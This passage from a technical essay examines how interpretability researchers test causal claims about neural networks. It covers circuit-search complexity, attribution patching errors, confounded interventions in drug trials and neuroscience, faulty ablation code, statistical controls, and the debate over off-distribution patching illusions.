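| Do some k or fewer neurons reproduce the output on their own? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Would removing some k or fewer neurons change the output? | NP-complete | At least as hard as NP |
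| Could the network lose any k neurons from a given group without a change? | coNP-complete | At least as hard as coNP |
| Which circuit reproduces the output and has at least one neuron it can't lose? | Easy | Unknown |
| Which neurons respond to one given set of inputs and not to another? | Easy | Unknown |

The first row is closest to the usual picture of a hard search and an easy check. A researcher who already has a candidate circuit can run it on the one input and compare its output with the network's. But if the claim covers all inputs, checking a single candidate may also take too long.

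Checking the claim in the third row is hard even for one input, because it concerns every possible combination of losses. To confirm that a network can lose any five of 100 neurons, a researcher may have to test about 75 million sets of five. If the group has only ten neurons, there are at most 1,023 sets, so testing them all is easy.

All these results describe the worst case, so the networks people actually train could be easier. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because existing search methods often find circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary.

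### What a search of 144 heads can guarantee

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 2^144, or about 2 × 10^43, subsets. Testing one subset takes a single forward pass per prompt, but testing all of them is impossible. Wang and colleagues avoided an exhaustive search by working backward from the model's output.

Automatic searches also take shortcuts. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, work out how many tests different searches need and what each one guarantees. For 144 heads, the numbers are roughly as follows:

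| Search | Tests | Guarantee for the resulting circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Binary search | 8 | At least one head is needed |
| Repeated passes, removing any head whose loss does no harm | Up to about 10,000 | Every head is needed, given the others |
| All subsets | 2 × 10^43 | No smaller circuit works |

For the binary search, the researcher puts the heads in any order and keeps only the first m. Keeping all 144 works and keeping none fails, so for some m the first m heads work and the first m − 1 don't. Halving the range eight times finds such an m. The last head kept is necessary to the circuit, but most of the others may be useless.

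The second guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a circuit with three parts, one holding an input x₂ and the other two each holding x₁. The circuit outputs the XOR of the three, which is x₂ because the two copies of x₁ cancel. Removing any one part breaks the circuit, but removing both copies of x₁ leaves a single part that still outputs x₂.

### A sample of inputs or all of them

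Intervention tests seem to need little compute partly because researchers run them on samples. If a circuit matches its network on all 1,000 randomly chosen prompts, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.3% of prompts of that kind, because (1 − 0.003)^1,000 ≈ 0.05. This calculation doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of possible prompts. Causal scrubbing also saves compute by averaging over a random sample of the permitted swaps.

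Testing a sample of inputs can't guarantee that a circuit matches its network on every input. A circuit with 30 yes-or-no inputs could agree with its network on all but one of about a billion combinations, and a sample of 1,000 would almost certainly miss the exception. That may be fine for describing typical behavior, but it is a serious weakness if someone might look for the exception on purpose.

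Hadad and colleagues measured what a stronger guarantee requires in small image-recognition networks. They ran the same greedy search twice, removing parts one at a time as long as the remaining circuit stayed close to the full network. In one version, they checked closeness on sampled images. In the other, they used a verifier, a program that calculates limits on a network's outputs over a whole range of inputs, in this case every image within a small distance of the originals.

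The searches with sampled tests took less than a third of a second on average, but only 9.5 to 46.5% of their circuits, depending on the dataset, stayed close over the whole range. All the circuits found with the verifier stayed close and were only slightly larger, but those searches took 3 to 50 minutes, thousands of times as long. The verifier's guarantee covers only images close to the ones tested, and current verifiers can't handle the largest models.

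### Attribution patching

Even sampled tests require many runs when there are many parts to test. Activation patching needs a separate run for every part on every prompt. With 100 prompts, testing the 144 heads of GPT-2 small takes only 14,400 runs, but testing its 36,864 MLP neurons takes about 3.7 million. Larger models have far more parts, and each run takes longer.

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda described in 2023, estimates all these effects at once. A backward pass, the same calculation that networks use in training, gives the slope of the output score with respect to every activation. The slope is how fast the score changes as the activation changes slightly. If patching would change an activation from a to a′, the estimated effect is

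slope × (a′ − a)

Researchers can use these estimates to draw up a short list, then test the parts on it with real patching.

The estimate is exact only if the score changes linearly with the activation. Suppose the score is the square of an activation, and patching raises the activation from 1 to 3. The score rises from 1 to 9, so the true effect is 8. The slope at 1 is 2 and the activation rises by 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4, half the true effect.

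Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the error comes from how the later layers respond to the patch. They propose adding half the curvature times the squared change, which in the example is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, exactly the missing amount. For large changes, they divide the patch into several steps and correct each one. They measured the average error for the five parts with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

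| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

The correction works well for indirect objects, except that a single step made the estimates for Pythia-410M much worse. It helps little with factual recall, where the errors remain too large for the estimates to reliably show the size of an effect.

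A short list can still be good if the estimates put the parts in roughly the right order. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, the top 20 heads by attribution patching included 19 of the true top 20. But an error can keep an important head off the list. The missing head, 4.11, ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by its estimated effect, because the estimate was less than a quarter of the true value. After correction, it ranked 12th.

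Correcting every estimate is often unnecessary. Zhang and Wang calculate a warning score for each part that compares the size of the correction with the original estimate. They got 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation by correcting only the parts with high scores. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) instead patches a few parts for real and uses the results to adjust the other estimates. In its tests on GPT-2, four parts accounted for 80% of the total error.

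Sometimes attribution patching's estimates are nearly useless. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) examines models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In one of them, π0.5, the correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.089, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The largest positive estimate was for changes to the direction named in an instruction, but real patching showed a negative effect.

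Exact tests catch only some of these mistakes. If attribution patching overrates a part, the part goes on the short list and real patching exposes the error, but a part it underrates is left off the list and never tested. It therefore makes sense to keep the short list longer than seems necessary and also to patch a random sample of the rejected parts.

### When testing is the slow part

In much of science, proposing a hypothesis is now faster than testing it. Cory-Wright argues in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery* that AI can produce explanations faster than researchers can test them, because laboratory experiments, clinical trials and peer review are hard to speed up. The essay gives no figures, but the history of the drug rentosertib fits the argument.

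Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI both to choose a drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. The causal hypothesis is that blocking TNIK slows idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) reports that the company identified the target at the end of 2019. Its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said that its fastest projects had taken 9 to 18 months to go from nothing to a drug candidate, and that after that "you're moving with the speed of traffic."

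An early (Phase 2a) trial gave 71 patients the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial took 16 months, from the start of enrollment in April 2023 to the last follow-up visit in August 2024, according to Springer Nature Communities' *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug*.

The results were promising but imprecise. Forced vital capacity is the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. According to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*, it rose by an average of 98.4 ml at the highest daily dose (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 ml on placebo (interval −116.1 to 75.6). The difference is about 119 ml, but combining the two intervals gives a rough range of −11 to 248 ml, so the drug may have had no effect on lung capacity.

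Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on September 9 that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large trial usually needed for approval. It plans to treat 320 patients for 52 weeks at about 50 sites. Proffitt reports that the company expects to enroll the last patient by November 2028, have initial results by December 2029 and win approval by September 2030. On that schedule, the main test will take more than three years, mostly because of the time needed to find patients, and will produce results ten years after the company identified the target.

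AI didn't make it cheap to find a treatment that works, only to propose one. If a proposal costs c, a test costs t, and a share p of the proposals are correct, then the expected cost of reaching the first correct one, with perfect tests, is

(c + t) / p

If proposals cost almost nothing and one in ten is right, finding a treatment that works costs as much as ten tests on average. Checking a single hypothesis is still cheaper than finding a correct one. Making proposals even cheaper would barely lower the total cost, while cheaper tests or proposals that are right more often would lower it a lot.

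Drug developers use early trials to decide which drugs to test in a large one, much as interpretability researchers use attribution patching to decide what to patch. The final test takes years of treatment in drug development, compared with a forward pass in interpretability. Zhavoronkov predicts that TNIK could play a part in more than 60 conditions. At 320 patients each, testing a drug for all 60 would take 19,200 patients. Insilico plans to measure proteins in its Phase 3 patients partly to decide which conditions to try next.

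## What if the intervention changes more than its target?

If an intervention changes something besides the supposed cause, that other change may have produced the outcome instead. This can mislead researchers whether the test is a drug trial that takes years or a forward pass that takes a second.

### What counts as an intervention

The philosopher James Woodward set out conditions that rule this out. They always concern a pair of variables, because a manipulation of X may be a fair test of its effect on one outcome and an unfair test of its effect on another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four conditions for testing whether X affects Y, which the table pairs with examples:

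| The manipulation must | A manipulation that fails | Usual safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Determine X alone, overriding its usual causes | Patients in a drug trial skip their doses | Supervised doses, or overwriting an activation |
| Affect Y only through X | An inert pill helps because patients expect it to | A placebo group and blinding |
| Have no cause that affects Y by another route | An experimenter checks the air pressure before setting a barometer's needle | Random assignment |
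| Leave Y's other causes unchanged, except those between X and Y | A hospital moves patients to a quieter ward when they start the drug | Treating both groups alike |

Checking these conditions requires causal knowledge, such as whether a quiet ward speeds recovery, but not knowledge of whether X causes Y. So the definition isn't circular in a way that would make experiments pointless.

Eberhardt and Scheines, in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, likewise require an intervention to be a direct cause of X "and only X". A manipulation that also changes other causes of the outcome is called "fat-handed". They do not require the intervention to override X's usual causes. For example, raising everyone's income by $10,000 leaves income dependent on education and family background, but it can still show what effects income has. Adding a direction to a model's residual stream is a "soft" intervention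 of this kind, since the amount of that direction already present still varies from prompt to prompt.

### Patients who can tell what they took

Suppose depressed patients improve by 4 points on some scale without treatment. A drug adds 2 points, and expecting to get better adds 6. Giving someone the pill then works by two routes:

pill → drug in the body → improvement

pill → expectation → improvement

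improvement = 4 + 2 × drug + 6 × expectation

Drug and expectation are each 1 if present and 0 if absent. The result of a trial depends on what the control group gets:

| Comparison | Pill group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill against nothing | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Pill against placebo, patients can't tell | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Pill against placebo, patients can tell | 12 | 4 | 8 |

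Random assignment doesn't fix the comparison with no treatment, because patients form their expectations after they are assigned. Recruiting more patients would only make the estimate of 8 more precise. A convincing placebo gives both groups the same expectation, so the effect of that expectation cancels out. Researchers also try to keep the people who rate symptoms from knowing which patients got the treatment, since the raters' expectations can affect the scores too.

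This kind of blinding is very hard with psychedelic drugs. *Short-Term and Late-Term Effects of Psilocybin on Symptoms in Major Depression* reports a trial comparing psilocybin with niacin, a vitamin that causes flushing. A year later, 16 of 17 patients in the psilocybin group and all 16 who answered in the niacin group correctly named their treatment. On day 8, the supposedly blinded raters correctly identified the treatment of 27 of 34 patients.

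*Control Group Outcomes in Trials of Psilocybin, SSRIs, or Esketamine for Depression* reports that control groups in psilocybin trials improved by 0.50 standard deviations, compared with 1.05 for placebo pills in antidepressant trials and 0.37 for waiting lists in psychotherapy trials. The treated groups did about equally well whichever drug they took. Some of psilocybin's apparent advantage may therefore come from control patients doing worse because they knew they had missed out, although the trials also recruited different kinds of patients.

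Researchers sometimes use a comparison drug with noticeable effects of its own, but this may not hide which drug a patient received. *Serial Ketamine Infusions as Adjunctive Therapy to Inpatient Care for Depression* compared ketamine with midazolam, a sedative. After one infusion, raters correctly identified 90.6% of the ketamine patients and 86.7% of the midazolam patients.

Patients who correctly guess their treatment may be guessing from their own recovery, so a correct guess doesn't prove that the blinding failed. *Efficacy and target engagement of dopamine agonist pramipexole for anhedonic depression* reports that 11 of the 18 people on the drug who guessed correctly gave their improvement as a reason. An effective drug would lead to such guesses even in a perfectly blinded trial, so it makes sense to ask patients for their guesses before the drug has had time to work. According to *Psychedelic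 Safety and Clinical Outcomes Across Exposure Patterns*, researchers checked the blinding in fewer than a third of 112 randomized psychedelic trials.

Some treatments combine several changes on purpose. In *MDMA-assisted therapy for moderate to severe PTSD*, both groups received psychotherapy, but only one also received MDMA. Symptoms improved by a clinically meaningful amount in 86.5% of the MDMA group and 69.0% of the placebo group. Comparing the MDMA group with untreated people would have mixed the drug's effect with the therapy's. Flameling, Aday and van Elk (2023) object in *Expectancy Effects Cannot Be Neglected in MDMA-Assisted Therapy Research* that most participants worked out which group they were in, so part of the 17.5-point difference may be due to their expectations rather than the drug.

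### Silencing a brain area and removing it

Neuroscientists often briefly silence part of an animal's brain to see which behaviors suffer. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) showed in two species that this can make an area seem necessary for a behavior that doesn't need it.

Researchers trained rats to press a lever twice, 0.7 seconds apart. They then injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into the motor cortex of five rats. The rats' paw movements became disordered, and they hit the right interval much less often. Stimulating the same area with light in another five rats also disrupted the skill. Yet rats keep this skill after permanent damage to the motor cortex. Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* reports that the team discovered the conflict by chance,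 after an injection damaged one rat's motor cortex and the team decided to destroy the area with a toxin. Ten days later, without any practice, the rat could still do the task.

To find out why, the team turned to zebra finches, whose song circuits are better understood. An area called Nif sends signals to HVC, the area that controls the timing of the song. Injecting muscimol into Nif made the songs of five adult birds resemble the babbling of young ones. But when the researchers destroyed Nif in five birds, the birds sang normally once they resumed singing two days later. Injecting the same dose of muscimol closer to HVC had no effect, so the drug hadn't disrupted the songs by leaking into HVC.

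The researchers then recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side of the brain. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of Nif, HVC's activity dropped at once, and some of the first songs afterward were badly degraded. The songs returned to normal by the second day and HVC's activity by the third. Apparently HVC depends on Nif for excitation but not for information about the song, and it can adjust to the loss. Otchy and colleagues call an area with this role "permissive", and one that supplies essential information "instructive".

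The muscimol test was a reasonable intervention on Nif's activity by Woodward's conditions, and it correctly showed that suddenly losing this activity ruins the song. But it was a fat-handed test of whether Nif supplies part of the song, because it removed the background excitation from Nif along with any information Nif sends. Zero ablation has the same problem when it removes a constant that later layers depend on.

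Permanent removal isn't always the better test, since other areas may take over the lost function. Here, though, each animal's skill returned in its original form without practice, so relearning is an unlikely explanation. How far a disturbance will spread is also hard to predict from anatomy. *Spatiotemporal constraints on optogenetic inactivation in cortical circuits* notes that silencing the thalamus makes activity in the cortex collapse, while silencing one side of a motor area barely affects the other side, despite the many connections between them.

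A language model's weights stay fixed after an ablation, so researchers can't wait a few days to see whether a skill comes back. They need other ways to separate the effect of removing the target from the ablation's side effects.

### Removing the wrong thing from GPT-2

An experimenter can overwrite exactly one activation in a network, but only if the code works as intended. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) audited an existing program for ablating heads in GPT-2 small and found that it never removed a head.

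Each layer of the model places the outputs of its 12 heads side by side, then multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them together. The program zeroed a twelfth of the numbers after this mixing. Suppose a layer had only two heads, with outputs 3 and 1, and the matrix turned these into their sum and difference:

| | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 4 | 2 |
| First head set to zero before mixing | 1 | −1 |
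| First number set to zero after mixing | 0 | 2 |

The last row isn't the result of removing either head. It discards some of what both contribute and keeps the rest.

Huang compared the faulty method with a corrected one on a copying task, in which the model sees four words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. The effects the two methods measured for the 144 heads had a correlation of 0.057, and their top-five lists shared no heads. The faulty ranking would not have looked suspicious by itself. Huang's code now tests that the ablation zeroes the chosen head's output and leaves the other heads' outputs unchanged.

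An intervention on a direction can be fat-handed even when its code is correct, because changing one representation may disturb another. *Representation in large language models* (2025) suggests checking that a probe trained to read Y still works after an intervention meant to change only the representation of Z. If the probe fails, the intervention had a side effect. It may have had one even if the probe works, since later layers can respond to changes too small to make the probe fail.

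### Measures with no room to move

GPT-2 small got none of Huang's 200 simple additions right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy on them. On the copying task it got 99.5% right, and with accuracy that high, an ablation changes the score only if it does enough damage to make another word the model's top prediction.

Huang instead used log-probability, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. It averaged −0.83 on the copying task, a typical probability of 44%, and −7.44 on the additions, or about 0.06%. Both averages can still fall. A drop of 0.4 on the copying task would lower the typical probability from 44% to about 29%, possibly without changing any answers.

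*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes six ways a faulty measurement looked like a finding, and it reports similar trouble with ceilings. In one experiment, changing Llama-3.1-8B's internal representation of how harmful a request was moved its tendency to refuse up or down with no clear pattern. The same changes moved the model's moral judgments consistently, so the intervention was working. The model already refused 83 to 100% of the harmful requests, so the refusal measure had almost no room to rise.

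Reblitz-Richardson inserted arguments for complying into the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, and none of seven refusals changed. A later series with stronger arguments changed six refusals out of ten. The first result had suggested that the model's reasoning could only push it toward refusal, but zero out of seven is compatible with a true rate of change of around 40%.

### Controls for luck and general damage

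Picking the best five of 144 heads will produce an apparent effect even if no head matters. If each measured effect were typically off by 0.1, for example, those five would average about 0.22 on the data used to choose them and about zero on new data. Huang therefore used half of the copying examples to choose the heads and the other half to measure their effects.

The next possibility is that removing almost any head would do similar damage. Huang compared the chosen heads with 1,000 random sets of five, and with another 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers. Matching the layers matters because four of the five chosen heads were in the first two, and everything later in the network builds on those. The table shows the average drop in log-probability on the held-out copying examples when one head is removed:

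| Heads | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| The chosen five | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Random heads | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Random heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.054 |

None of the random sets matched the chosen five in either model. These comparisons needed no extra runs, because Huang had already measured every head's effect. The whole GPT-2 analysis took 199 seconds on one computer without a graphics processor.

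The number of random sets limits how strong the evidence can be. Huang's p-value is (k + 1) / (B + 1), where k of B random sets do at least as much damage as the chosen one. Its minimum is about 0.001 with 1,000 sets and 1/6 with five. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) averages five random selections for each number of heads removed. That is enough to roughly estimate the typical damage, but too few to tell us much about how often a random selection would have an unusually large effect.

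A head can pass these controls without being specific to copying. Removing one of the chosen GPT-2 heads also lowered the log-probability of correct sums, by about 0.27 on average. The difference between its effects on the two tasks was 0.139, and 7.8% of random sets showed a difference at least as large. When Huang repeated the analysis with 500 examples per task, the difference shrank to 0.056 and the p-value rose to 0.274. Huang concludes that removing the heads affects copying but may do so partly by disrupting the model in general. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the chosen heads did pass the specificity test (p = 0.001).

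Arithmetic is a weak choice of unrelated task here because GPT-2 small can't do it. A task the model does well would show more clearly whether removing these heads damages its other abilities.

Comparing an intervention's effects across tasks can mislead. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization*, mildly disturbed the early or late layers of several models and had them predict the token three places ahead. Relative to encyclopedia text, disturbing the early layers seemed to hurt predictions on math solutions more than disturbing the late ones did. This result could be mistaken for evidence that early layers specialize in math.

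The real reason was that disturbing the late layers made the models predict a single space at 70 to 91% of positions in the math solutions, where spaces are common targets. Accuracy on those targets rose from about 2% to between 79 and 95%, which hid the damage to predictions of other tokens. Excluding spaces and other blank tokens reversed the pattern in all three models examined in detail. A comparison task therefore needs a similar mix of tokens to predict, or the researcher has to compare each kind of token separately.

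When an intervention pushes a model along a direction, the matching control is a push along a random direction of the same length. Reblitz-Richardson found that pushing Llama-3.1-8B along a "harmfulness" direction reversed 23% of its decisions to comply or refuse. In a later test that included 20 random directions, the harmfulness direction reversed none, while some random directions reversed more than half of the close calls. So the number of reversals was apparently poor evidence about harmfulness.

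### Testing the measurement itself

A null result is informative only if the test would have detected a real effect. Researchers can check this with a positive control, a case in which the effect is known to be present.

Reblitz-Richardson tested whether the refusal direction in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model, lies within a small set of directions that represent moral content. The test measured how much of a direction falls within the set. At the last token before the model's answer, directions known to represent moral content scored only 0.40 to 0.47, while random directions scored as high as 0.557. A low score for the refusal direction at that position would have been uninformative, because the test didn't separate even the known moral directions from random ones there.

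Another check is whether the estimated contributions of all the model's parts to the refusal direction add up to the total. In OLMo they added up to 3.05 times the total, because the calculation left out a rescaling step. This error passed the original check, which required only that the sum be at least 90% of the total. With the rescaling step included, the sum was 0.9999 times the total.

Reblitz-Richardson saw each of the six faults in only one or two models, all within a single research program, and the list includes only errors that somebody caught. The program's published work contained another error, reporting that late layers were 7 to 15 times more fragile than early ones. Correcting for differences in activation scale across layers reduced the ratio to about two. Repeated readings before publication missed the error, and a fresh review found it afterward.

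## Is a test valid if it puts the network in a state it never reaches on its own?

Even with correct code, the right target and good controls, an intervention can put the network in an off-distribution state, one that ordinary inputs don't produce. The network's behavior then shows how it handles that state, which may not be how it handles ordinary text.

### How real values combine into an unreal state

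A patch can put the network in a state it never reaches on its own, even if every number in the patch comes from a real run. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose two of a layer's numbers, plotted as a point, always fall within a disc of radius r. One input gives a point r to the right of the center, and another gives a point r above it. If a researcher combines the first point's horizontal position with the second's vertical position, the new point is √(r² + r²) = r√2 from the center, about 41% farther out than any point the network reaches by itself.

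Swapping numbers like this can put the network in a state it never reaches on its own, unless values that occur separately also occur together in every combination. Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex shapes (those without dents or holes), only a box with sides parallel to the axes meets this condition. Activations in a language model are unlikely to form such a box. For example, texts that mention Rome are more often in Italian, so the numbers representing these two facts will tend to vary together.

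The researchers checked three common methods on language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations in two conditions. The second method uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features, and replaces the original activation with the rewritten version. Distributed alignment search learns which rotated dimensions to swap.

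They compared the altered activations with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, which measures how far one cloud of points would have to move to become the other. For all three methods, the altered activations were farther from the natural ones than a matching set of natural activations was. Off-distribution states are therefore common, but we can't tell from this measurement how often they lead researchers to a wrong conclusion.

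### Harmless and pernicious divergence

An unusual state does no harm if the rest of the network ignores what is unusual about it. Write ψ for everything the network computes from the patched layer onward, and X for a set of activations at that layer. Grant and colleagues define the behavioral null-space as

N(ψ, X) = {v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X}

This set contains every change v that a researcher could make to any activation in X without affecting the output. For a claim about the output, such a change is equivalent to adding zero. It could still mislead someone making a claim about a unit between the intervention and the output, because that unit may respond to the change even if later layers cancel the response.

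Whether a change is in the null-space depends on which states X contains. Suppose later layers use only the sign of a number, and a patch lowers it from 4 to 1 in a context where it is normally close to 4. The combination of number and context is new, but the output stays the same. The change of −3 is in the null-space if X contains only states where the number is 4, but not if X also includes a state where it is 2, because subtracting 3 there would flip the sign.

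Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious if it activates pathways that ordinary inputs leave unused. They illustrate this with a small network that answers A if its score is above zero and B otherwise. The score is the sum of three units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive. There are two kinds of A input and two kinds of B input. A researcher computes the average difference between A and B activations and adds it to the B activations:

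| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Ordinary A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patched B, first kind | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Patched B, second kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change the answer to A, as the researcher hoped. But the first patch does so entirely through unit 3, which is inactive on every ordinary input, so the result provides little evidence about how the network normally recognizes A.

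A patch can also have effects that the test doesn't reveal. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, C, which depends partly on a signal from the context. In the unpatched network, that signal has to exceed 1.25 to produce C, but with unit 3 active, 0.75 is enough. A researcher who tested only contexts with signals below 0.75 would see the expected answer every time. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioral change, and point out that nobody can rule it out by testing every context.

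### A direction that works only in the test

In the best-known case of this problem, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching along a direction can change a network's answer even if the network doesn't use that direction on ordinary inputs.

Suppose a layer has two numbers, x and y. The later layers ignore x, so it is inert. They would respond to y, but y is dormant, meaning that it is 0 on every ordinary input. Prompt A gives (1, 0) and prompt B gives (−1, 0). A researcher runs prompt B and copies something from prompt A:

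| Copied from A into B | Resulting (x, y) | What later layers receive |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| x alone | (1, 0) | 0 |
| y alone | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The diagonal direction (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |

To copy the diagonal, the researcher sets x + y to its value on prompt A, which is 1, and leaves x − y at its value on prompt B, which is −1. This gives x = 0 and y = 1. The inert number differs between the prompts, and the patch converts that difference into a change in the dormant number. Copying either number alone, or both together, has no effect.

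Makelov and colleagues looked for such a direction in GPT-2 small, using the indirect-object task. They paired sentences that differed only in which name came first, such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same text with "John and Mary". The circuit's S-inhibition heads send its name movers a signal for which position to avoid, so copying this signal from one sentence to the other should make the model predict the wrong name.

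They used distributed alignment search to find one direction in the MLP of layer 8, which lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to play little part in the task. They found another in the residual stream after that layer. An MLP of this size computes 3,072 numbers and then compresses them to 768 before adding them to the residual stream. At least 2,304 of its 3,072 dimensions, or three-quarters, are therefore inert. The table shows results for names and sentence patterns that the search had not used:

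| Copied from the other sentence | Reduction in logit difference | Share of wrong names |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its inert part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that name movers can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

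A reduction of 100% would remove the model's average preference for the right name. The MLP direction produced a reduction of almost 50%, but most of this effect disappeared after removing a component that can't affect anything by itself. Copying the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. The residual-stream direction passed both checks.

Makelov and colleagues then searched for a direction in an MLP with random weights and outputs similar in size to the real MLP's. They patched that direction and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. The effect was even larger than with the real MLP. Since the search can find such a direction regardless of what the MLP has learned, finding one isn't good evidence of what it has learned.

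Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern with facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Patching one direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect vanished without the direction's inert part. This helps explain an earlier finding that researchers can edit a fact, by changing a model's weights so that it gives a different answer, even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Across layers 20 to 35, they showed that a common kind of edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention on one direction, and that this intervention also relied on the inert part. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the fact was stored where the researcher changed the weights.

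### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues, whose group had developed distributed alignment search, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They regard such directions as part of how a network really represents information. Ordinary activations vary in many ways that later layers ignore, so a genuine representation may well have a large inert part.

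Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the inert part of a direction is an unfair test, because it rejects a direction that both sides accept. Their example is a three-unit network from the original paper. It copies its input x to the first and third units, leaves the second at 0, and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, so the output equals x for every input. If a researcher runs the network on 1 and copies in the third unit's value from a run on 5, the output becomes 5. Both sides agree that this unit carries the signal, but part of its direction is inert, because a change of (0, −1, 2) does not affect the output. When they remove that part and patch along the remaining (0, 0.4, 0.2), the output is only 1.8.

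This calculation depends on the length of the direction. Makelov and colleagues' formula for patching uses directions of length 1, but (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter. After rescaling to length 1, the patched units are (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so the accepted direction passes. This contradicts Wu and colleagues' claim that rescaling would make the test look even worse. The supposedly illusory direction in this network, the diagonal of the first two units, also passes, because removing its inert part leaves the same direction. So the test can't distinguish the good direction from the bad one here. It does work in the two-number example, where removing the inert part of the diagonal leaves only y, and copying y does nothing.

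Wu and colleagues' objections to the language-model evidence are stronger. The MLP direction produced the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. A patch can greatly reduce the logit difference without changing behavior. If a model gives one of two names a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers that to 0.5025, the logit difference halves, but the model still prefers the same name. Makelov and colleagues reply that circuits often spread a signal over several parts, so three parts with an effect this large could together change which name the model prefers.

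In the experiment on facts, each direction came from a single pair of facts and was not tested on others. Wu and colleagues suspect that many directions could make a model return a particular answer, so finding one provides little evidence about how the model recalls facts in general.

The two groups agree on much of what happens in GPT-2. Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment and got the wrong name 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, and they too concluded that the MLP contains hardly any information about the names' positions. The remaining dispute is partly about which description of a layer to prefer. In the two-number example, the output y equals half of (x + y) minus half of (x − y). On ordinary inputs y is 0, so both terms equal x/2 and cancel. The layer's ordinary outputs therefore fit two descriptions equally well: that the layer does nothing, or that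 it contains two signals that always cancel.

Makelov and colleagues doubt that real signals often cancel almost exactly. They expect a direction of this kind in every MLP between two parts that communicate through the residual stream, and it would be surprising if all those MLPs were involved. Together with the random-weight result, this makes a good case that their MLP direction doesn't show how GPT-2 normally does the task, but it doesn't follow that every direction with a large inert part is misleading.

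### Shouldn't strange states make a hypothesis look worse?

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* defends its use of averages by arguing that off-distribution states should usually hurt performance. This is reasonable, because training has adapted the later layers to ordinary states. If it is right, off-distribution states would mostly cause tests to reject true hypotheses.

The argument fails when researchers count a change in behavior as success. If they remove a part to show that it is necessary, any damage caused by putting the network in an unnatural state looks like evidence for their hypothesis. The argument therefore fails for the OpenAI researchers' own test of removing their circuits.

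It also fails if a search picks out the exceptions. Strange states may rarely produce the answer a researcher wants, but distributed alignment search looks for directions that do, so it can return even a very rare exception. This concern is weaker for OpenAI's circuits, which also came from a search, because that search could only keep existing nodes or hold them at their averages. It had much less freedom than a search over all directions.

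### Keeping patched states close to ordinary ones

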